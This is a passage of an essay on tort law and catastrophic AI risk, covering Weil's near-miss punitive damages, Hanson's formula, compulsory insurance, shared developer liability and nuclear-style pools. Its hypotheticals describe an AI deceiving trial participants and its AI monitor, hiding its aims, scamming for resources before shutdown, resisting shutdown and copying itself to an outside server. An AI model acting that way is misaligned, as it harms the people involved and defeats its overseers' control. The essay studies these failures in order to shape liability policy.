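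Share prices move a great deal even without a disaster. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within a week of the offering, as Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). Another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), reports that they were about 45% above that by 4 December. The company's market value swung by more than $600 billion in about two weeks.

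Market value does matter for deterrence, however, because shareholders can lose all of it even if victims never receive it. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would reduce the chance of a $14.2 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, preventing $14.2 billion of expected harm. A company that thinks only about losing $81 billion in cash would expect to save $81 million, so it would refuse. A company whose managers want to protect a market value of $1.75 trillion would expect to save $1.75 billion, so it would accept. This is a reason to expect more care from a valuable company than we would from its cash alone. But much of the market value would disappear after a catastrophe even if nobody sued, so liability accounts for only part of this incentive. And $1.75 billion is still only about an eighth of the benefit to society, so the company would refuse many precautions worth taking.

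One response would be to let only companies with enough assets to cover the possible harm do dangerous work. Shavell objects that this would exclude too many companies. A chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage but have expected losses of only $100,000, because accidents are rare. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would willingly pay the $100,000 and might run the plant with tolerable care. The objection is stronger for AI catastrophes, because requiring developers to be able to pay $14.2 trillion would exclude every company in the world. Criminal penalties don't depend on a company's assets, since a manager can go to prison even when the company has nothing left, but Shavell cautions that imprisonment is costly to society.

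Smaller AI companies can run out of money over much more ordinary harms. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Florida case, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 after facing lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

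The winning bid was about 3% of the earlier $1 billion valuation. At $14.2 million per death, it would cover two deaths, and bereaved families would have to share it with any other creditors. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the bankruptcy, and the company had already agreed to settle the Florida case. Still, the fall in price shows that an AI company's peak valuation may be a poor guide to what people with claims against it can recover. Character.AI says the chatbot service will keep running.

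## Can penalties for near misses stand in for the catastrophe?

A company that could never pay for a catastrophe might still be able to pay for risking one. Weil's main answer to the judgment-proof problem relies on near misses, which are harms small enough for the company to pay for but caused in a way that suggests they could easily have been far worse. After a near miss, the court would award ordinary compensation for the harm that occurred, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that the company risked.

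### A clinical trial that goes wrong

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly. Instead of reporting the problem, it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and deceives a second AI system assigned to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

The system was not doing what its operators wanted, and they found this out after limited harm. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it had the chance to do much more damage. The people who deployed this one probably could not have been confident that it would fail in the less harmful way.

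Suppose each of 100 participants suffered $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, which would have caused $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000 in compensation.

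The $20 million is meant to deter, so it need not all go to the participants. Weil has considered putting part of it into an AI safety fund.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Suppose there are 40 near misses for every catastrophe, and each safety regime reduces both in the same proportion. A $5 billion penalty for each near miss then adds up to $200 billion per catastrophe. The developer's expected costs then equal society's under every regime, so it chooses the comprehensive regime instead of the basic one.

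### Hanson's earlier version

The economist Robin Hanson proposed something similar in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" refers to a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it. Hanson was less worried than some, and wanted a policy that would help a great deal if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low. He argued that because many things have to go wrong in the extreme scenario, cases in which only some of them do should be much more common. For example, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail.

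Hanson's formula for damages is

D = (M + H) × Fⁿ

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are fixed numbers that lawmakers would choose. The exponent n counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners monitoring it, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others.

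Take the clinical trial, with H at $10 million, and suppose lawmakers had set M at $1 million and F at 10. If the jury finds that agency and deception contributed, the company owes $1.1 billion. If it also finds negligent monitoring, the company owes $11 billion.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit discretion much, because several of the conditions are matters of degree. He also sees no good reason to weight them equally, and prefers a formula based directly on the size of the risk, even if its terms are harder to estimate.

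### Weil's formula

Weil sets out that formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages for one plaintiff are

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages for, such as the $2 billion in the clinical trial.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- CT is the total payable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause.
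- EP measures how closely the catastrophic risk is linked to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the payable harms.

Each participant in the clinical trial has 1% of the compensation. If all the injuries are equally linked to the catastrophic risk, the last fraction is 1, and each participant receives 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

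Suppose the same system also made a billing error that cost another 100 people $100,000 each. Precautions against billing errors do little about deception, so let EP be 0.2 for these people and 1 for the trial participants. The average is 0.6. Each trial participant would receive about $16.7 million and each overcharged person about $3.3 million, and the total would still be $2 billion.

Courts would also need a line between harms that go into N and harms that ordinary compensation can handle. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, although his paper set the line at $1 trillion. He would start low and raise the line for a company that proved it could insure itself for more.

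### When near misses are rare

The $20 million awards give the right incentive only if the company was certain to face the lawsuit. If only one such risk in ten leads to a lawsuit, the company expects to pay only $200 million. The textbook remedy is to multiply the damages, here by ten, which would bring the expected payment back to $2 billion. But the total award would then have to be $20 billion, or $200 million to each participant.

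Weil's formula produces the larger award if CT is the harm the company could have expected beforehand. If there was a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in injuries, CT is $1 million and each participant's share rises tenfold. But when Weil explains how a court would estimate CT, he treats it as the harm the system actually did, which is $10 million. The award then stays at $2 billion, and the incentive is a tenth of what it should be. Courts would therefore have to use the expected harm, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how likely the near miss was.

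A $20 billion award may be more than the company has. A company with $5 billion in assets would expect to pay only $500 million, a quarter of the expected harm, so the original problem remains in a milder form.

The necessary penalty for each near miss is the harm from the catastrophe divided by the number of near misses expected per catastrophe. Weil says that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that with only ten, they are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. The table applies this formula to two companies, one able to pay $5 billion and the other $81 billion.

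| Harm from the catastrophe | Near misses needed per catastrophe if the company can pay $5 billion | If it can pay $81 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, as in the clinical trial | 200 | 13 |
| $14.2 trillion, the official value of a million lives | 2,840 | about 175 |
| $116 quadrillion, the same value applied to everyone alive | 23 million | 1.4 million |

These numbers of near misses are needed to make the company pay for the whole risk, but fewer can be enough to make it take a particular precaution. In Ramakrishnan's example, eight near misses per catastrophe would call for a penalty of $25 billion each. The developer could pay only $5 billion of that, but it would still choose the comprehensive regime because it is such good value. For extinction, the numbers needed are far out of reach under any plausible assumption about near misses.

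### Will near misses happen at all?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the main doubt with Weil: a very capable AI system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between. Weil gave two kinds of intermediate case. One is a failed attempt to take control, in which a system scams people to build up resources before its operators shut it down. The other involves a system with narrow or short-term goals, such as one that aims only to finish its clinical trial, whether or not it is caught afterwards. Even if one system would never produce a near miss, a slightly different version might, so a developer unsure which it had built would still have a reason to be careful.

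Weil also argued that the plan doesn't need many near misses, and strictly speaking doesn't need any. A company that expects to pay for them will try to avoid them, and in the ideal case nobody collects damages. Filan replied that ten would be much better than one, because some victims won't sue and juries will reach different figures. Weil agreed that a few would help and said the possibility of having too few was a real concern.

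In Lawfare, Weil writes that there are no strong reasons to think near misses will be unlikely. But there are also none to think they will be common, and their frequency probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. Someone who tries to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help may well fail several times, or hurt a few people, before anyone succeeds. A system that hides its aims until it can achieve them would avoid near misses on purpose. Weil's penalties would do least against such a system, which he himself describes when explaining why the clinical trial should alarm us. If near misses turned out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

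Also, no one can sue over a near miss unless it injures someone. If a developer catches its model trying to copy itself to an outside server and stops it in time, the episode may reveal as much danger as the clinical trial did, but there may be no victim and therefore no award of damages.

### Removing the small accidents and keeping the large risk

A company could also respond to the penalties by preventing the near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the company in the clinical trial is certain to face the $2.01 billion bill. For $50 million it can add a filter that stops the system from recruiting patients dishonestly but leaves its general tendency to deceive people. For $300 million it can work on that tendency and halve the catastrophic risk.

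The company buys the filter because it removes the whole $2.01 billion bill, although it prevents only $10 million of expected harm and leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. The deeper repair would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would save the company only about half of the bill.

Weil's formula gives some protection against this. If the filter is imperfect and the system still injures the patients one time in ten, the award rises to $20 billion. The company's expected punitive damages are still $2 billion, so it gains almost nothing from the filter. Weil acknowledges that this works only while some harm that can be compensated remains, but the company must also be able to pay the award. If it had only $5 billion in assets, the imperfect filter would cut its expected bill from $2.01 billion to $500 million.

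Weil's other protection is the weighting by EP and EA. Since a cheap filter can prevent the patients' injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk, those injuries have a low EP and should receive a small share of the penalty. But the weights only divide the total among the plaintiffs, so if every injury in the case has the same low EP, the fraction is 1 and the weighting changes nothing. If a court refused punitive damages for such injuries, the company would have no reason to buy the filter, but it would also pay nothing for the catastrophic risk. The penalties have to attach to accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that these may be hard to find.

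Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the precautions against ordinary losses are largely the same ones that reduce the extreme risks: better security against theft of the model, stronger containment, and closer monitoring of what AI agents do. His example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, and Weil says the worst scenarios would involve the same failures. One incident can't show how often small and large risks have the same cause, but it does show that the link is more than hypothetical.

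### Can a jury estimate a 0.2% risk?

Weil proposes that expert evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the probability that the system is capable of it and the probability that it would do it if it could. If the first is 10% and the second is 2%, the combined chance is 0.2%. Multiplying each combined chance by the harm and adding up the results gives a minimum value for N, since the evaluators may have missed some ways. They could also consider more general signs of danger, such as deception, resistance to being shut down, and a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

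Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose between them. Weil told AXRP that juries need not be precise, because companies respond to the average award they expect, so unbiased errors do no harm. This is true of small errors, but experts on AI risk can disagree by factors of ten or more, and errors that large don't cancel out. If half of all juries put the 0.2% risk at 2% and the other half put it at 0.02%, the awards would be $20 billion and $200 million. Their average is $10.1 billion, about five times the correct award of $2 billion.

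Weil's strongest reply is that no policy avoids the need to estimate the risk. Regulators must also estimate it, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be, and they must do so before a failure has provided evidence of how dangerous the system is.

The jury's advantage is smaller than this suggests. Weil wants N to reflect what a reasonable person would have estimated when the company trained or released the system, given what the company knew or should have known. After the failure, evaluators know which dangers to look into, and they may find warning signs that the company should have noticed. But the jury may not raise the probability simply because something went wrong. It has to answer much the same question a regulator would have faced at release, with better evidence of what the company could have discovered.

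If anyone could answer that question well at release, the government could charge the company $2 billion then, without waiting for a near miss or multiplying the charge to allow for the ones that never happen. Weil, who once campaigned for a carbon tax, told AXRP that he does not favor a similar tax on AI because nobody can yet measure in advance how dangerous a system is. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

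### Recklessness, and a ratio of 200 to 1

American courts award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan quotes the standard test, which requires an "evil motive" or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". A company that released a model despite clear warnings from its own staff might meet that test, but a merely careless company would not, and neither would one that took reasonable care and owed compensation only under strict liability.

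Weil wants to drop the state-of-mind requirement for punitive damages. He argues that if their purpose is to correct for harms that companies would otherwise not pay for, the company's state of mind is irrelevant. Shavell and the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky made a similar argument decades ago about injurers who escape being sued, and courts did not adopt it. Weil suspects that many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval. He told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to adopt his argument either, although he thinks they should.

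State legislatures could abolish the requirement by statute. Companies would then also know about the penalties before the first case, whereas judges can change the rule only once a case reaches them. That matters if AI develops faster than lawsuits proceed.

The Supreme Court has held, however, that the US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages, and no state can override that limit. In BMW v. Gore (1996), the Court struck down a $2 million award to a car buyer who had lost $4,000, a ratio of 500 to 1. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), it struck down an award of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion he wants. The $20 billion award for rare near misses would have a ratio of 2,000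 to 1.

Weil notes that some precedents support high ratios. In TXO v. Alliance (1993), for example, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss. The lead opinion relied partly on the millions of dollars the victim could have lost if the defendant's scheme had succeeded. This reasoning resembles Weil's argument about near misses.

Philip Morris v. Williams (2007) is probably a worse obstacle for Weil than the ratio. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. It also said the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would have fallen on people other than the 100 trial participants. Weil thinks a statute could help with due process by giving companies fair notice of the penalties, but notice alone would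 not answer this objection.

### Who has taken up the idea?

Weil has kept punitive damages in his framework. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of his February talk at Harvard, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), lists them among the framework's main parts. His 2024 draft, now called *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, is due to appear in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. A July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, argues for strict liability, and in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) turn to financial markets for help with extreme risks.

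No court or legislature appears to have adopted penalties for near misses. Weil has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make developers strictly liable for some of what their models do, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Liability for AI Harms*. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) opposes a Rhode Island bill introduced in February, which it describes as imposing strict liability for "actual harm to non-users".

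The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of its model bill, does not mention penalties for near misses. The bill's strict liability would apply only when an AI model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes at least $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. If the 100 participants in Weil's trial survived, they would have to sue under existing law.

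## Can insurance, shared liability or a public fund close the gap?

When a company can't pay for the harm it causes, the law can arrange for someone else to pay. It can require the company to buy insurance, make competitors pay the remainder (shared residual liability), or use public funds. All three would get more money to victims, but they make the company more careful only if its own costs rise with the risk it creates.

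| Device | Who pays, and when | Limit | Does it compensate? | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays premiums beforehand; the insurer pays after the harm | The size of the policy | Yes | Yes, if safer developers pay lower premiums |
| Shared residual liability | The other developers, after the harm | Whatever they can pay together | Yes | Only through pressure from the other developers |
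| Nuclear model | A private insurer, then every reactor owner, after the harm | About $16.3 billion for an accident at one US reactor | Yes, up to the limit | Weakly |
| Public fund | Taxpayers, after the harm | Whatever the legislature votes | Yes | No, unless the state charges riskier companies more |

### Compulsory insurance

The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has $5 billion in assets and could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without insurance, it chooses the basic safety regime, which leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, over the comprehensive regime, which costs $190 million more and leaves a 0.1% chance. Suppose the law makes it carry $50 billion of liability cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then $500 million with the basic regime and $50 million with the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime now saves $450 million in premiums,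 more than its extra cost, so the developer chooses it even though the cover is only a quarter of the harm.

The developer also pays the premium before any harm occurs, and someone else calculates it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, thinks this matters because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer can also refuse to sell cover, which keeps a model off the market if the law forbids releasing it uninsured.

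All of this assumes the insurer can tell a comprehensive regime from a basic one. If it can't, it has to charge the same for both, and the developer goes back to the basic regime.

Insurers have sold cover against hacking for more than two decades, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that they did little to make their customers safer. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. They assessed customers with long questionnaires but mostly set prices by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also lacked good evidence on which protections worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after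 an attack sometimes kept such details out of the record in case someone sued.

Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise reduce their customers' liability without reducing the danger. They expect better results for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and may become frequent enough to study. That fits the Texas drilling study, in which compulsory insurance worked for accidents that insurers already understood.

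Trout gives reasons to expect more of catastrophe insurance than of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers avoided intrusive checks because customers could go elsewhere. AI developers could not, because catastrophe cover would be compulsory and so large that insurers would have to pool their money to provide it. With few past accidents to study, the pool would have to inspect developers and work out how their systems might fail. American nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect reactors. When a utility ignored warnings from the nuclear industry's own safety body, the body passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

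An insurer with no rivals can demand access to a developer's systems, but its inspectors would not know which safeguards to require, because nobody yet knows which ones make a frontier model reliably safe.

### Will anyone sell the cover?

In April 2026 The Information reported that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, calls this regulation by withdrawal. One insurer's proposed wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentions AI in the complaint.

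The 80% figure is easy to misread, because the requests concern ordinary policies for businesses in general, and approval gives an insurer an option that it may never use. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Abraham and Sharkey, whose view CSIS also reports, think the worry is exaggerated, because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably grow, as one did for hacking.

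For frontier developers, the more serious problem is that the policies are too small. Specialist AI cover stops at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million. Adding $300 million to the $5 billion developer's assets would put $5.3 billion at stake, but the developer would need more than $8 billion at stake for even the advanced regime to be worth buying. Insurers hesitate to offer more because one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurance normally relies on most customers not having accidents at the same time.

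OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up their own insurance companies, known as captives. A captive brings in no outside money unless it buys cover from other insurers. If the law accepted a captive as proof of insurance without requiring it to buy this cover, a developer could comply by moving its existing assets from one account to another.

Compulsory cover has a cost even when insurers will sell it. Mark Geistfeld argues, in a paper abstract posted by the law professor Christopher Robinette, that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers. Customers then pay for both, through their own premiums and through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability for AI could cost the public more than the extra safety is worth. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt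 the health insurers too.

### Making the other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe, all the others should pay the rest. US states already have similar funds, which pay out when a member insurance company becomes insolvent. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

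Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer has four competitors and causes the $200 billion catastrophe. The developer pays its $5 billion, and the competitors owe the remaining $195 billion.

| Developer | Can pay | Share of the remainder | Owes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 billion | – | $200 billion | $5 billion |
| B | $80 billion | 40% | $78 billion | $78 billion |
| C | $80 billion | 20% | $39 billion | $39 billion |
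| D | $30 billion | 30% | $58.5 billion | $30 billion |
| E | $10 billion | 10% | $19.5 billion | $10 billion |

Victims collect $162 billion instead of $5 billion. D and E go bankrupt over an accident they did not cause, and B nearly does. The law could make C pay the missing $38 billion, since it still has $41 billion. But C would then have paid $77 billion, almost as much as B, despite having half of B's share of the risk. The table also overstates what the companies could pay, because a catastrophe would probably reduce every AI developer's income and share price just when they had to pay.

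The scheme does not change A's incentive, since A loses $5 billion either way. Any improvement has to come from its competitors. If A moved from the basic to the comprehensive regime, it would be $145 million worse off, but the other four's expected payments would fall by about $1.4 billion. They could therefore pay A $145 million to switch and still be much better off. Friedman expects developers to respond in similar ways, such as by agreeing to outside audits, sharing safety tools or setting up a joint insurance fund.

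B, C and D would each gain even by paying the whole $145 million alone, but each would prefer that someone else paid. Five companies could probably agree on who pays, but it might not be possible with fifty, each with a small share. Such payments would also reward A for looking dangerous.

To check on A, its competitors would need to see how it trains and secures its models, which is what it most wants to hide from them. They would also have to cooperate without breaking competition law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Companies that meet to agree on testing could also agree to raise prices, or set standards that no new competitor could afford. An exemption would be safer if it covered only written agreements that a regulator had reviewed.

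Another weakness is that the formula bases shares on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size. Weil objects to a tax on AI because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and that objection applies here too. A developer that halved its risk through better testing would owe the same share as before.

Friedman would normally make the others pay only after the responsible developer had nothing left, so that it could not pass on costs it could pay itself. He would consider exceptions for a company too important for society to lose, such as one close to a major safety breakthrough, and might make it repay the others over time. An exception would further weaken A's incentive, and $5 billion was already too small an incentive.

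### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has had a scheme along these lines since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site with a large reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion altogether. With a 5% surcharge and the site's own insurance, the total comes to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that limit the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay.

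The owners put no money into the second layer in advance, but they must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. Under the regulations in the eCFR (2026), if an owner doesn't pay, the NRC can do so instead, take a claim on the owner's property and eventually end its licence. Friedman's scheme would need similar guarantees. Victims might still wait, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, and the full sum takes more than six years at that rate.

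No accident has yet required payment from the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima was far larger. Its operator, TEPCO, had paid ¥11.7 trillion in compensation by March 2026 and expects to pay ¥13.8 trillion in total, according to official audit figures in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (2026). That total is $87 billion at about ¥158 to the dollar, the rate implied by World Nuclear News' *JAIF estimates economic impact from nuclear power plants* (2026). The Congressional Research Service calculates that the US limit for a three-reactor accident like Fukushima would be $47.8 billion, a little over half of TEPCO's expected total. The limit for a single reactor is less than a fifth of that total.

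These comparisons leave out the cost of dismantling the plant, which The Nation's *TEPCO books 903-B.-yen special loss over N-plant decommissioning* puts at ¥8 trillion, or about $51 billion. A sensible limit is also hard to set in advance. The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) reports that five years after the accident, the Japanese government nearly doubled its estimate of the total cost, from ¥11 trillion to ¥21.5 trillion.

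TEPCO could not pay on its own, so the state advanced the money and is recovering it partly from the whole industry. Nuclear operators contribute ¥194.6 billion a year, of which companies other than TEPCO pay about ¥127 billion ($800 million) for an accident they didn't cause. The auditors calculate that recovery will finish in fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan, and in 2065 if TEPCO's share price and extra contributions stay at recent levels. Taxpayers cover the interest. The arrangement has compensated victims, but Japan created it after the accident, so it can't have made TEPCO more careful beforehand.

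Trout wants to apply the American model to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance. The cap and the single defendant are meant to keep premiums affordable and let insurers commit more money to each developer. A cap need not make developers more careless, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay. Trout argues that a cap well above those assets, backed by insurance, would be an improvement. He doubts that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them scale back their activity.

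Weil also supports compulsory insurance but wants developers to be liable for more than insurers can cover. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding punitive damages for catastrophes too large to insure. Weil's argument about limited assets also counts against a legal cap on liability. The $1 billion precaution from the earlier example makes a $14.2 trillion catastrophe 0.1 percentage points less likely. It would reduce the expected liability of a developer with a $200 billion cap by only $200 million, so the developer would refuse it. Developers would therefore buy some precautions against the largest harms only under a higher cap. If a developer can't make such a risk small, doing less of the risky activity may be the right response.

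A liability cap is most dangerous when premiums do not reflect safety. If the law limited the $5 billion developer's liability to its $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, the developer would have nothing of its own at stake and would drop even the basic regime.

A $1.5 million premium gives the owner of a nuclear site little reason to spend heavily on safety, but nuclear power also has a strong regulator, the NRC, which can shut the plant. CSIS adds that reactors are few and easy to locate, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes with no common regulator. It still prefers Price-Anderson's layers to a fund that relies on the government alone. An industry report it cites suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS would put federal money above both.

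### Harm that crosses borders

A national scheme may do little for victims abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for models in four fields where harm crosses borders. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international funds compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and reached victims in war zones and in countries with weak courts. The funds also shielded manufacturers from lawsuits so that they would deliver quickly. For AI, such a shield would remove the incentive that liability is supposed to provide. Tran also finds public money harder to justify for a commercial technology, because the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits.

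In a financial crisis, governments cooperate through the International Monetary Fund because delay hurts all of them at once. They cooperate much less on environmental damage, which builds up slowly, so each country can wait for the others to act. Tran doubts that most AI incidents would be as urgent as a financial crisis, and expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement harder.

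Nuclear treaties come closest to a working system. Under the Paris Convention, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, its government €500 million and the member states together €300 million. Claims go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. But the combined minimum of €1.5 billion is tiny compared with Fukushima's costs, and a treaty protects only its members. Until the late 1980s, an accident in a Paris country did not automatically create liability to victims in countries that had joined the separate Vienna Convention.

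Without a treaty, a victim has to find a court willing to hear the case and establish which country's law applies. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not pursue the case. Tran uses it to show how difficult these questions are even with one victim and one company. Even if the mayor had won, he might not have been paid. A court can generally seize only property within its own country, so if OpenAI had refused to pay and had no assets in Australia, he would have needed an American court to enforce the judgment. That court could have declined, for instance because American law protects speech more strongly than Australian law does.

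A country could avoid part of this problem by making foreign developers buy local insurance before they sell there. In shipping, nearly all major oil terminals already turn away tankers without liability cover, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012 after the United States and its allies cut off its access to that cover. But an insurance requirement would be harder to enforce for a model that anyone can download, because the model doesn't have to pass through a checkpoint like a port. Countries with small insurance markets might also have no local insurer able to offer the cover.

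### What no pool can pay for

Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The five developers in the example above could together raise $205 billion, just over 1% of that. A pool the size of Price-Anderson's would cover about 0.1%. A government can pay more because it can tax and borrow for decades, but much of the money then comes from the people who suffered the loss.

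Insurance, shared liability and public funds all move money from people a disaster spared to people it hurt. If a disaster hurts nearly everyone, there is little money to move, and it is not much use to survivors if no hospitals or farms are left. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

A premium could still deter a harm that no pool could pay for. The fair premium for a 0.1% chance of $14.2 trillion in damage is $14.2 billion, and having to pay it would give a developer a reason to reduce the risk. No private insurer could honestly sell that policy, because it could never pay the claim. A government could collect the same sum as a fee, but Weil objects to taxing AI because nobody can yet measure the danger in advance, and that objection would apply to the fee too.

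## Why do thinly spread and long-delayed harms escape the courts?

A company may have enough money to pay for the harm it causes and still never pay, because nobody wins a case against it. When harm is thinly spread, each victim may have too little at stake to sue, or no way to prove what caused the loss. When harm is delayed, the company may have closed or the deadline for suing may have passed by the time anyone notices.

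### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose an AI shopping assistant takes secret commissions for recommending slightly worse deals, which costs each of its 200 million users $5. The total harm is $1 billion, but no user will sue alone, because the court fee is more than $5. If nobody else sues either, the company has no financial reason to spend even $1 million to fix the assistant.

Larger losses can go unclaimed for the same reason if they are expensive to prove. A user who lost $50,000 wouldn't sue if it took $150,000 of expert testing to show that the model was at fault.

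### A 23% chance that AI was the cause

In most civil cases, the claimant must show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the injury. This is hard to show for injuries that also happen without AI. Suppose a certain kind of mental breakdown normally affects 100 people per million each year, but 130 per million among a chatbot's users. The chatbot causes 30 of the 130 cases, so the chance that it caused any one victim's breakdown is 23%. If nothing distinguishes those 30 from the other 100, all 130 lose in court. With 210 cases per million, the chance would be 52% and all 210 would win.

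The table assumes that the chatbot has 100 million users, each case does $100,000 of harm, and every victim sues. The last column shows the results under proportional liability, an alternative rule that lets each victim collect a share of the loss equal to the probability that the company caused it.

| Cases per million users | Total cases | Cases the chatbot causes | Harm it causes | Company pays under the 50% test | Company pays under proportional liability |
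|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 13,000 | 3,000 | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |
| 199 | 19,900 | 9,900 | $990 million | $0 | $990 million |
| 210 | 21,000 | 11,000 | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |

At 130 or 199 cases per million, the company escapes liability every time. Scholars call this the problem of "recurring misses", according to Ben-Shahar's (1997) survey of the economic research, *Causation and Forseeability*.

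The 50% test can also make a company spend too much. At 210 cases per million, the company could avoid its $2.1 billion bill by cutting the rate to 199, so it might spend far more than the $110 million of harm this would prevent. It would then have no reason to prevent the remaining 9,900 cases.

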